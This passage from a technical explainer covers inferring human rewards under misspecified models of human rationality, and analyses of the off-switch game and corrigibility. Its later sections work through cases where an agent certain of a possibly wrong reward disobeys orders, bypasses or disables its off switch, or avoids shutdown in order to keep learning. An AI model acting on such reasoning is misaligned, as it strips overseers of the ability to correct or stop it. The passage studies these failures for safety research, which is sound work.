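Chan and colleagues changed one part of this formula at a time to get eight kinds of imperfect planner, including the Boltzmann-rational one. Raising the transition probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them produces a planner with an illusion of control, which treats likely outcomes as nearly certain. Lowering γ produces a short-sighted planner.

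The learner applied Bayes' rule exactly in 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. It watched up to 30 steps of behaviour at a time. Its score was the log loss, the average of −ln(posterior probability of the true reward), so lower is better. A learner that ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 rewards equal probability would score ln 64, or about 4.16.

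With the right human model, evidence can't make this score worse on average. But a learner that assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could score worse than its prior, and so worse than if it had watched no one. The wrong model also did great harm in a driving simulation.

The learner that wrongly fixes β at 2 shows how this can happen. Say it initially assigns equal probability to the true value, θ = 1, and to θ = 0.5. Its log loss is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69 before any evidence and typically about 8.3 after 100 choices.

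Chan and colleagues give a more natural case from a gridworld. A person who looks no more than four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a bigger one is beyond their horizon. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one.

The errors were much smaller when the learner assumed the right kind of irrationality. In many cases it did far better than the Boltzmann learner even when it assumed the wrong strength for the bias. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low γ and a fixed planning horizon. This suggests that a designer should worry more about which biases people have than about their exact strength. Learning the biases from data is harder. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a 2019 attempt to learn the human model and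 the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical problems.

Using simulated people, Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can reveal more about their reward than rational people, if the learner models them correctly. In the driving task there were four possible rewards, so the prior's log loss was ln 4, or 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner's log loss was still 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the log loss fell to 0.690.

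### A bound on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) whether improving the human model always improves the inferred reward. They studied the maximum-likelihood estimate rather than the whole posterior, but with a broad prior and plenty of data, the posterior usually concentrates around that estimate.

The positive result bounds the squared error in the reward by a multiple of the error in the human model. The model's error here is a KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for the person's true reward, averaged over the situations the person gets into.

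With unlimited data, a short argument gives the bound. Let L(θ) be the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the learner's predictions for reward θ. The learner settles on the value θ̃ that minimises L, while the true reward is θ*. Suppose that L curves upward everywhere, with a second derivative of at least c. Since L is flat at its minimum,

L(θ*) ≥ L(θ̃) + (c/2)·(θ̃ − θ*)².

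L(θ̃) can't be negative, so

(θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c)·L(θ*).

L(θ*) is the error in the human model. For the learner that fixes β at 2, it is 0.083, and c is 0.42 if θ lies between 0 and 1. The reward error, measured in θ, is therefore at most 0.63, and its actual value is 0.5. Because the bound is on the squared reward error, making the model error 100 times smaller lowers the maximum reward error only tenfold.

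The guarantee is much weaker when c is small. If the learner assumes β = 10, c falls to 0.0045 over the same range, and the squared error could be up to 440 times the error in the model.

Hong and colleagues call the condition on curvature strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. They give a small navigation problem where the condition fails because going up is the best move for θ below 4 and above 6 but not in between. The condition also fails whenever potential shaping is possible, since the likelihood is flat in that direction and c is zero. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the reward is identifiable.

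They also bound the model error that particular biases produce. If the person discounts by γ′ and the learner assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2·|A|·R_max·|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With two actions, rewards up to 10, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this allows up to 36 nats. In the town example, the same change of discount factor moves the choice probabilities by less than two percentage points. The formula shows that the error vanishes as γ′ approaches γ, but it is far too loose to tell a designer how accurate γ has to be.

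In their experiments, smaller model errors did go with smaller reward errors. Some simulated people moved through a gridworld and either underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or were short-sighted. Others played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. Ten real people then played a version of the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads off to the side.

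Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten people's pooled play and treated it as the true human. They started with a learner that assumed near-perfect play. As they mixed more of the imitation into its model of the human, its estimate of the pad's position improved.

These results are encouraging, but they come from easy cases. Each experiment had one unknown reward parameter, so nothing like the shaping problem could arise. The learner's model also moved directly towards the truth, whereas a real designer might fix one bias and leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

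### Why there is no general guarantee

Hong and colleagues also proved that the bound fails without such assumptions. For any human model and any finite record of continuous actions, such as how hard somebody pressed a pedal, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the model's predictions in every situation and for every reward. The squared error in the reward inferred from that record is still more than half the largest possible.

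The bias makes the person slightly more likely, under one particular reward, to take actions within tiny intervals around the recorded ones. The intervals are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but a learner that knew about them would take the record as strong evidence for that reward. Someone would have to design the bias after seeing the data, and Hong and colleagues reasonably doubt that this would happen in practice.

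Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach negative conclusions even with unlimited data. They treat a human model as a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes the function f, but the person really follows g. The learner sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

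1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. f and g are not the same function.

The first condition matters most because it keeps the learned reward close to the true one. The second requires the learner to do well when its model is right, and the third ensures that the learner never sees behaviour to which its model assigns zero probability.

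The definition needs a distance between rewards. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for using the ordinary distance between parameters, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its parameters a lot but not its ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate instead remove everything that can't affect the ranking, such as shaping, then scale both rewards to the same length and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways.

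An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), used a simpler test. The learned reward passes if it gives exactly the right ranking of policies, or at least the right optimal policies. The table shows which errors the common human models tolerate under this test, if the learner knows the environment and the discount factor.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the whole ranking right | Errors that leave the optimal policies right |
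|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β, as long as it is positive | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Entropy-regularised | A wrong weight λ on entropy | A wrong λ, and others with no simple description |

The Boltzmann model does fairly well here. If the aim is to find the best policy in the same environment, it requires only that the person's most frequent choice be the best one. People who pick whatever comes first in a list may not meet even that condition.

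None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that, however small the error in the discount factor, the learned reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which puts the two rescaled rewards at an angle of 60 degrees or more. In 2022, they had expected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward.

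In the town example, the person goes out from home 71% of the time and enters the café from the street 87% of the time. The person's true γ is 0.9, but suppose the learner assumes 0.89. Both rewards in the table then fit these percentages.

| Step | Simple reward | Extreme reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Home to street | 0 | −890 |
| Street to home | 0 | 1,000 |
| Street to café | 9.2 | 1,009.2 |

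The simple reward is only 8% off the café's true value of 10. The extreme one adds a potential of −1,000 in the street, which cancels out at γ = 0.89 but not at the person's real discount factor of 0.9. There, walking back and forth between home and the street forever is worth about 1,047, compared with 1,009.2 for entering the café, so an agent that planned with this reward and the correct γ would never get the person their coffee.

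So the behaviour doesn't rule out a disastrous answer, as the theorem shows, but a Bayesian learner whose prior favours moderate rewards would give this particular one very little probability. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays in the set.

Another of their theorems shows that no continuous human model can guarantee a distance below 1 under arbitrary small changes in the person's behaviour. The Boltzmann and entropy-regularised models are both continuous. For example, with β = 1, a nearly indifferent person with θ = 0.01 picks the first option 50.25% of the time, and one with θ = −0.01 picks it 49.75% of the time. A shift of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, which counts as the largest possible error.

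However, that error would lose the person only 0.01 per choice. The measure ignores the size of rewards by design, so it can't distinguish a reversed trivial preference from a reversed important one. That is sensible if somebody later optimises the reward very hard in another environment, but the theorem is less worrying than it sounds for an assistant that makes the same kinds of choice as the person did. When preferences are strong and the unknowns are few and identifiable, the bound by Hong and colleagues is probably the better guide. Skalse and Abate's result deserves more weight for a large table of rewards in a sequential problem.

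### When the learner is wrong about the options

A learner can also model a person's errors correctly and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper packet next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

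Suppose a person can walk only along a path with three squares of lava or one with four, and chooses the one with three. The robot starts out considering two rewards equally likely, −1 or +1 per lava square, and assumes β = 1. If it knows the real options, it assigns a 73.1% probability to the person disliking lava. If it thinks the alternatives were paths with one and two squares of lava, it assigns an 88.1% probability to the person liking lava. Each further choice of this kind multiplies the odds in favour of the false reward by 7.4, so after ten such choices the odds are almost 500 million to one.

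Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by whether the best option in either set was really open to the person and by how the robot's assumed set relates to the real one. They tested each class with 24 simulated cases in gridworlds with lava and a goal. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the real options, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | Options the robot assumes | Mean regret |
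|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All the real ones and some false ones | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of the real ones and some false ones | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All the real ones and some false ones | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Some of the real ones and some false ones | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the error often didn't change what the robot did. But one B3 case had a regret of 24.7. B3 is the only class where the person's choice can be the worst option the robot knows about. When this happens, the robot updates towards the opposite of the true reward, as in the lava example.

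The exact symmetry between A1 and A2 arises because, if the person would choose the same thing from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets changes the sign of the regret. When both orders are equally likely, the average regret must be zero.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. In the lava example, adding the real path with four squares to the robot's set of options lowers the probability it assigns to the person liking lava from 88.1% to 73.1%, but the robot still wrongly believes that the person probably likes lava.

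Most of these option sets were random. In one more realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end. They walked through lava to reach it, although the robot's options included a route that avoided the lava by never finishing. This small misunderstanding of the task was enough to produce a regret of 0.67.

### What a check of the predictions can find

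A learner can look for such errors by comparing its predictions with what the person does. The simplest warning is a choice that the model rules out because it is outside the set of options the robot assumed the person had. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default. This warning never appears in the lava example, because the robot knew about the path the person took.

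A model may fit badly even when it treats none of the observed choices as impossible. In the earlier example with one and two units of each good, the best-fitting reward predicts 65% and 77%, while the true figure is 73.1% for both. After about 400 choices, a standard significance test has about an 80% chance of detecting this mismatch.

The learner that fixes β at 2 passes every test of this kind, because its predictions are exact. Exposing the error requires a setting where the true and false models predict different choices. One way to create such a setting is to add something whose value is already known. Suppose we offer the person either the first option or the second option plus a payment worth 0.7 to them. With θ = 1 and β = 1, they pick the first option 57.4% of the time. The learner estimates θ = 0.5 with β fixed at 2, so it predicts 40.1%. About 65 such choices would probably reveal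 the error, as long as the person chooses as carefully when a payment is involved as they do otherwise.

The learner has little reason to request those choices itself, because it is already almost certain of θ and calculates that they would add almost no information. A designer who wants this check has to require it explicitly.

A similar method works for the reward models used to train language models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares these models' preferences with people's while isolating one feature of a response at a time, such as its length or use of jargon. It reports that the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of these evaluations. The models preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time. Ordinary accuracy on a mixed set of comparisons might not reveal this preference for structure, because good answers often have more structure too.

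Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models were still biased towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on these problems. They also found new biases, including one towards the styles of particular models. Their correction reduces the simpler biases with little labelled data, but someone has to identify each bias first.

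These studies show that learned rewards for language models are systematically wrong. They don't show how much of the error comes from the human model, because the training data and the network can produce the same biases. No one seems to have directly repeated the earlier experiments for language models, varying only the assumption about how people choose.

### Low confidence as a warning

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to notice that its hypothesis space is missing something. The robot infers β together with the reward. If no reward in the space explains what the person does, the best fit is a low β, which the robot treats as a sign that the person may care about something it can't represent.

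Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee and a person repeatedly chooses between two routes for it. The person's reward gives a weight of 1 to avoiding a laptop and a weight of 2 to keeping away from the person, but the robot has no feature for the second. In each pair, one route is a unit better at avoiding the laptop. Half the time that route is also a unit better at keeping away from the person, and half the time the other route is.

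With β = 1, the person picks the laptop-safe route 95.3% of the time when their two concerns agree and 26.9% of the time when they conflict. The robot sees them pick it 61.1% of the time on average. If the robot fixes the laptop's reward weight at 1, it infers β = 0.45, whereas it would have inferred β = 1 from someone who cared only about the laptop.

The low β also partly protects the robot, because it makes each choice shift the posterior less. This resembles tempering, except that the robot infers how much to downweight the choices from how well its candidate rewards explain them.

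A low β may mean that a feature is missing or that the person is careless. Asking the same question twice can help tell these apart. A careless person who picks the laptop-safe route 61.1% of the time, whatever the pair, gives the same answer twice 52% of the time. The person with the hidden concern does so 76% of the time, because their choices depend on something that stays the same when the pair is repeated. Habit would also make people repeat their answers, so it is best to leave some time between the two questions.

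The method also works only if the missing factor makes behaviour look random. Someone who nearly always takes the first item in a list is very predictable. If the list always has the same order, the robot will infer a strong preference for that item and a high β, so it will be most confident in the cases where its inference is most wrong.

### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) is about features that the robot knows about but the person neglected while teaching. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer carefully around the laptop but forget to keep the mug away from themselves. A learner that assumes the person paid equal attention to every feature takes this as evidence that they don't mind the mug coming close.

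The robot first sorts its features into three groups. It uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to find the features that the person neglected, and a language model to find those that are irrelevant to the task. It then edits its posterior before asking anything:

- For features that the person demonstrated well, it keeps what it has learned.
- For neglected features, it discards its estimate and starts again from a flat prior.
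- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the weights near zero.

Next, the robot asks the person to choose between pairs of movements, and picks each pair to give the most information about the reward. The questions are mostly about the neglected features, since nearly all the robot's remaining uncertainty is about those. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on, and models the person's answers as depending on those features alone.

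In simulations with a robot arm, the edited prior beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. A standard learner must use its first questions to correct the false conclusions it drew from the demonstrations. In a study with real users, the edited prior and the explanations each significantly improved the reward estimates, and they worked better together.

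The user study makes this better evidence than most of the results above, but the method has two weaknesses. It assumes that the robot starts with a list of every feature that matters, so the robot can't discover one that is missing from it. It also replaces the earlier assumption about attention with the assumption that people consider only the feature they are asked about. If the robot asks people to think only about the distance to themselves but they also think about the laptop, it will attribute the laptop's effect to the wrong feature.

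## What happens to deference as the agent's uncertainty shrinks

A person can correct an agent that has learned the wrong reward only if the agent defers when they object. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the reward can give an agent a reason to defer. By the same calculation, this reason fades as the posterior concentrates, whether or not it concentrates on the true reward.

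### The gain from deferring

A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is u. The person knows u, while the robot only has a belief about it. The robot can act at once, which is worth u, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait, leaving the person to allow it or press the off switch. If the person allows the action with probability π(u), the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is

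Δ = E[π(u)·u] − max(E[u], 0).

A rational person allows the action exactly when it is good for them, so

Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

Δ can't be negative, because max(u, 0) is never below u or 0. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. If the action looks good on average, Δ is the average harm that the person's veto prevents.

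The veto has value only because it depends on u. If the switch were pressed at random, regardless of u, waiting would be worth a fixed fraction of E[u], and the robot would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

Suppose the assistant in the running example can get the first option for the person at a known loss to them of 0.5, so that u = θ − 0.5. If its belief about θ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, then u has mean μ = 0.5 and

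Δ = σ·φ(μ/σ) − μ·Φ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The table follows an assistant whose σ starts at 1 and shrinks as it observes choices made with β = 1.

| σ | Choices observed | Gain with a rational person | Error rate that cancels the gain | Gain if β = 10 at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.198 | 22% | 0.192 |
| 0.25 | about 80 | 0.0021 | 0.4% | −0.0050 |
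| 0.1 | about 500 | 0.000000005 | 0.000001% | −0.0043 |

The fourth column assumes that the person is equally likely to make a mistake whatever u is. After 500 choices, the assistant would defer only to someone who errs less than about once in 90 million decisions. The last column assumes a Boltzmann-rational person who takes far more care over the switch than over the earlier choices. When u = 0.5, that person presses the switch wrongly only 0.7% of the time, but after 80 choices even that error rate makes waiting worse on average than not waiting.

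Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot is certain of the reward, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. They don't regard this as a defect in every case. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out the opposite risk, that a robot with too much uncertainty will ask about everything and be too inefficient to be useful.

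### Certainty is enough, even when it is false

In these calculations, the assistant compares its options using its own belief, and the formula for Δ does not include the true value of θ. An assistant that settled on the wrong value would therefore lose its reason to defer just as fast as one that settled on the right value.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, make this explicit in a version where the robot learns from data. The person first sends a record of their preferences. The robot uses it to update a Gaussian process prior over the person's utility function, and then decides whether to implement a new option, keep the status quo or defer. The person's choices contain random noise, both in the record and at the switch. Benavoli and colleagues prove four results:

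- If the person is rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
- If the person is rational and the robot is certain, deferring is as good as the best alternative.
- If the person is noisy and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If the person is noisy and the robot is uncertain, deferring is optimal when the uncertainty is large enough relative to the noise.

Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to a person who makes mistakes. In their set-up, a robot that is certain is also correct, because its prior is the distribution from which the person's utility is drawn. But they note that the results depend only on whether the posterior is deterministic, so a robot that was certain and wrong would behave the same way.

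Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 utility functions, with 30 noisy preferences for each. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate posterior sometimes did, and the choice among three approximations made little difference. The first robot had seen the same evidence as the others, so its certainty came only from discarding the posterior's spread, as ordinary reward models do.

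Asking can also inconvenience the person. If an interruption lowers their utility by 0.001, the assistant in the table should still consult a rational person when σ is 0.25, since the gain is 0.0021, but not when σ is 0.1. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if asking lowers the person's utility at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

### Fully updated deference

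The off-switch game has a single decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an agent that can look ahead may stop deferring much earlier, while it is still very uncertain, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and prints an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

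In one example, an AI assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips, leaving red paperclips and yellow staples.

Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Picking one of the remaining two is worth 0.5 on average, and so is making half of each. If the AI allows the shutdown, people will pursue what they want themselves, and suppose this achieves 0.6. Deferring then looks best, and it would look better still with more candidates, because the AI's guess would be less likely to be right.

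But the AI can also avoid the shutdown, find out what people want, and then make the right product. If finding out reduces the reward by, say, 0.05, this option is worth 0.95. If Doob's theorem applies to its model, the AI already expects to become certain of the reward, so it can see this option from the start. Its present uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to ask questions, but not to let anyone switch it off.

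Russell replies that continuing to observe is itself an action, which the AI can announce and let people veto. He sees no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless. But if it might do harm, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it, and the usual argument for deferring applies.

Within the off-switch game, Russell is right. A rational person who knew that the AI would find the right answer would let it continue, since 0.95 is better than 0.6. If the programmer still tries to switch it off, either the programmer is making a mistake or people want something outside the AI's hypothesis space. An AI that gives the second possibility zero probability has to conclude that the programmer is mistaken. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies only to an agent that thinks people can err and whose hypothesis space leaves out what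 they want.

Russell draws nearly the same conclusion, but counts it in favour of assistance games. He says an AI could become certain of a very bad reward only if its prior gave zero probability to everything else. Yudkowsky answers that the AI doesn't have to be certain, because it will stop investigating once it expects no further evidence worth the effort, and then maximise the mean of whatever distribution remains. He thinks that for any prior anyone knows how to write down, that mean would be far from what people value. Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that people can't correct, and the answer depends on how the posterior behaves.

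### If the posterior settles on the true reward

Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that an agent which knows the true reward has no need to defer, because it resists shutdown only when shutdown would make people worse off by their own standards. In the paperclip example, if people do want red paperclips, the AI's resistance gets them 0.95 instead of 0.6. Yudkowsky agrees that such a system would be aligned, but says that it still wouldn't be correctable, and that a small error in writing it could leave people with no way to fix it.

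*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who repeatedly orders a robot to take an action. The robot uses the orders as evidence about the reward, then takes the action that looks best, even if it differs from the order. The paper proves that a robot acting on its posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, if its model is right. If its estimate of the reward is consistent, the robot eventually disobeys exactly the mistaken orders, so the probability that it obeys tends to the probability that the order is optimal.

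In the running example, the person orders the worse option 26.9% of the time. A robot that knows θ = 1 therefore obeys 73.1% of the orders and gains the person an average of 0.269 per order. If β were 10, it would disobey only about 45 orders in a million and gain the person almost nothing. Milli and colleagues conclude that disobedience eventually benefits less rational people more, but that the benefit takes longer to appear because they give noisier evidence.

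Russell adds that the posterior doesn't have to reach the exact truth. If the prior excludes the true reward but includes one whose pursuit would give people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, he thinks the result would probably still be far better than people's unaided efforts. That is reasonable, but his condition is about outcomes, and a reward can predict behaviour almost perfectly and still lead to terrible outcomes in a new environment, as in the town with the jammed lock.

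Certainty about the reward also doesn't remove every reason to defer, because people may know facts that the agent doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant and a person both know the reward from the start. The assistant has some code for deleting files and knows whether it is legacy or modern. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

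| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person has to give the same answer for legacy and modern code because they can't see which kind the assistant has. The best they can do is allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which is worth 1.75.

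An assistant with no uncertainty about the reward still defers when it has modern code, because a mistake would crash the computer and only the person can prevent the crash. When it has legacy code, it acts without deferring, even to a perfectly rational person, because it knows something they don't. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less often. Once the assistant has learned the reward, how much it still defers depends on the person's other advantages.

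### If part of the reward stays undetermined

A posterior that settles on an identified set always keeps some width, but the agent will go on deferring only if it expects to learn something from the person's decision about the part it doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when an agent can't learn anything more about its reward, it behaves exactly as if the mean reward were certain.

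In the earlier example with β between 0.5 and 2, an action worth taking only if θ exceeded 0.7 kept a 23% chance of being a mistake, because more observations do not change the conditional prior. The person knows θ, so if they decide rationally at the switch, waiting for their decision is worth 0.024 to the assistant, no matter how many ordinary choices it has seen.

At the switch, the person compares θ with a known loss, so their decision also provides a new kind of evidence about θ. Once a rational person has allowed the action, the assistant knows that θ exceeds 0.7 and has no reason to ask about the same action again. Each answer therefore leaves less reason for this kind of deference.

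Deference also depends on the person taking more care at the switch than elsewhere. If they decide there with the same β as before, they are fairly careless, and waiting for a single decision loses them about 0.13 on average. The assistant would then go ahead without asking, despite the 23% chance that it is wrong.

Other kinds of ambiguity produce no deference. Suppose an assistant gives 99% probability to a reward under which its plan is worth 0.5 and the person nearly always chooses well. It gives the other 1% to the opposite reward, under which the plan is worth −0.5 and the person nearly always chooses badly. The person will almost certainly allow the plan in either case, so their decision can't help the assistant tell the two cases apart. The assistant therefore gains nothing by waiting for the decision, and the remaining 1% never makes it more willing to stop.

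It is hard to preserve deference by keeping the agent uncertain. If people's decisions reveal what they value, the agent can learn it and then stop deferring, but if their decisions don't reveal it, the agent has no reason to defer in the first place. Avoiding both outcomes would require a continuing supply of new questions on which people know more than the agent does.

### If the posterior settles on the wrong reward

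The learner that wrongly fixes β at 2 settles on θ = 0.5. Suppose it considers replacing the first option with the second plus something worth 0.7 to the person. It estimates that this change is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, but the true value is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. After 10,000 choices, its estimate is about 18 posterior standard deviations above zero, so it assigns essentially no probability to the person being right to stop it.

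As in the earlier choices with a payment, the person rejects the replacement 57.4% of the time and the learner assigns rejection a probability of 40.1%, so a press of the switch is not unusual under its model. The learner calculates that waiting is worth 0.12 and acting at once is worth 0.2, so it bypasses the switch, and the person loses 0.3 each time.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent can ignore people even when its posterior has not concentrated at all. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's examples, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to a person and a safe alternative is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent calculates the action's value as 2 + 52θ.

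According to the faulty formula, the action is worth either 2 or 54, so it beats the safe alternative in both cases. The robot may not know θ, but it doesn't expect the answer to change its decision, so it ignores the person's orders. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the person then loses 50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the game's expected value is negative whatever the person orders, even if there is an off switch that the robot may ignore.

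Deference thus depends on whether the agent is uncertain about the sign of u. Uncertainty about other parameters is irrelevant if learning their values would not change its plan. Carey notes that the off-switch game's theorems assume a correct posterior, and argues that people need an off switch most when this assumption fails.

Milli and colleagues studied the more ordinary error of giving the robot the wrong features. Their simulated person cared about ten features. A robot that also tracked some irrelevant ones obeyed more often than a robot with the right list, and its advantage over a robot that always obeyed still rose to the maximum. A robot that lacked some of the ten features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

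The earlier coffee-carrying robot, which has no feature for keeping away from the person, shows how this happens. Once it has learned that the person likes to protect the laptop, it always takes the laptop-safe route, which the person orders 61% of the time. A robot with both features would obey 84% of the orders. With the missing feature, the robot leaves the person an average of 0.5 worse off per trip than the best route would. If it obeyed every order, they would be only 0.21 worse off.

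Errors in β do less harm to obedience in this model. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales the estimated reward, but one that uses the posterior mean can behave differently, because β determines how much weight the evidence gets relative to the prior. Neither result helps the learner that fixed β at 2, because it compared the inferred reward with a separately measured loss.

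A posterior that never settles, as with the indifferent person, is dangerous for a similar reason. If the learner thinks the person errs at the switch 1% of the time, it will defer only while it is less than 99% sure of its current favourite. After 10,000 choices, it is still that unsure in only about 4% of records. In the rest, it would override the person to secure one option, and after more choices it might override them for the other.

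### Whether a shutdown order can reveal the error

Some defenders of Bayesian agents reply that a shutdown order is itself evidence of a missing hypothesis. If people try to stop an agent that believes it has learned what they want, the agent has observed something it thought very improbable. These defenders suggest that about 30 bits of such evidence, equivalent to a one-in-a-billion event, should convince the agent that its hypothesis space is incomplete. They argue that a good reasoner would then look for new hypotheses instead of insisting on the old ones.

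Reserving some probability for an unknown hypothesis works best when the agent expects people to be careful. If the agent believes that its action is worth 0.5 and that the person decides with β = 10, it assigns a probability of 0.7% to each press of the switch and about one in 500 million to four presses in a row. If it had reserved a probability of one in a million for an unknown hypothesis under which the presses would be expected, then after four presses the odds would favour that hypothesis by about 500 to one.

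The defenders' advice depends on the reserved probability. An agent that divides all its probability among a fixed list of rewards and human models can only move probability between items on the list, however strange the evidence. To follow the advice, it needs either a catch-all hypothesis or a procedure for extending the list, and neither is part of ordinary Bayesian updating.

The evidence must also be improbable under every hypothesis on the list. If the agent gives a 1% probability to the person being persistently confused about this action, a hundred presses are no less probable than one under that hypothesis, and the agent will conclude that the person is confused. Defenders answer that the agent could talk to people and find out whether they seem confused or seem to have good reason to be frightened. That would help if the agent judged those conversations reliably, but a false model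 of humans might lead it to misjudge them too.

The learner that settled on θ = 0.5 is a harder case. Because it already expects frequent presses, each decision at the switch provides only about 0.09 bits of evidence against its model on average. It would need to see about 340 decisions to accumulate 30 bits, but it won't see any once it has disabled the switch.

Milli and colleagues propose that the robot check for the problem before it is allowed to disobey. For an initial period, it follows every order. In each round, it also computes the action it would have taken had it estimated the reward from that order alone. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, that action should nearly always match the order, because almost any sensible order is the best action under some set of feature weights.

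The exceptions are orders that no weights can explain. Suppose a robot knows only how fast and how smooth a route is, and it has three routes, which are poor, middling and good on both measures. No combination of weights makes the middling route the best. If the person orders it anyway, perhaps because it passes a window they like, the robot would disobey even the first such order. Frequent disagreement of this kind suggests that a feature is missing, and the robot then remains obedient permanently.

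In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the standard one when features were missing and equally well when they were not. However, the test wouldn't detect anything wrong with the mug robot, because with only two routes, some weight on protecting the laptop explains any single order.

Carey describes a worse failure, in which the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always chooses the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect throughout the trial period. The robot then starts acting for itself and always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore instructions to shut down while believing that it is doing what the person wants.

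### Shutdown that does not depend on the posterior

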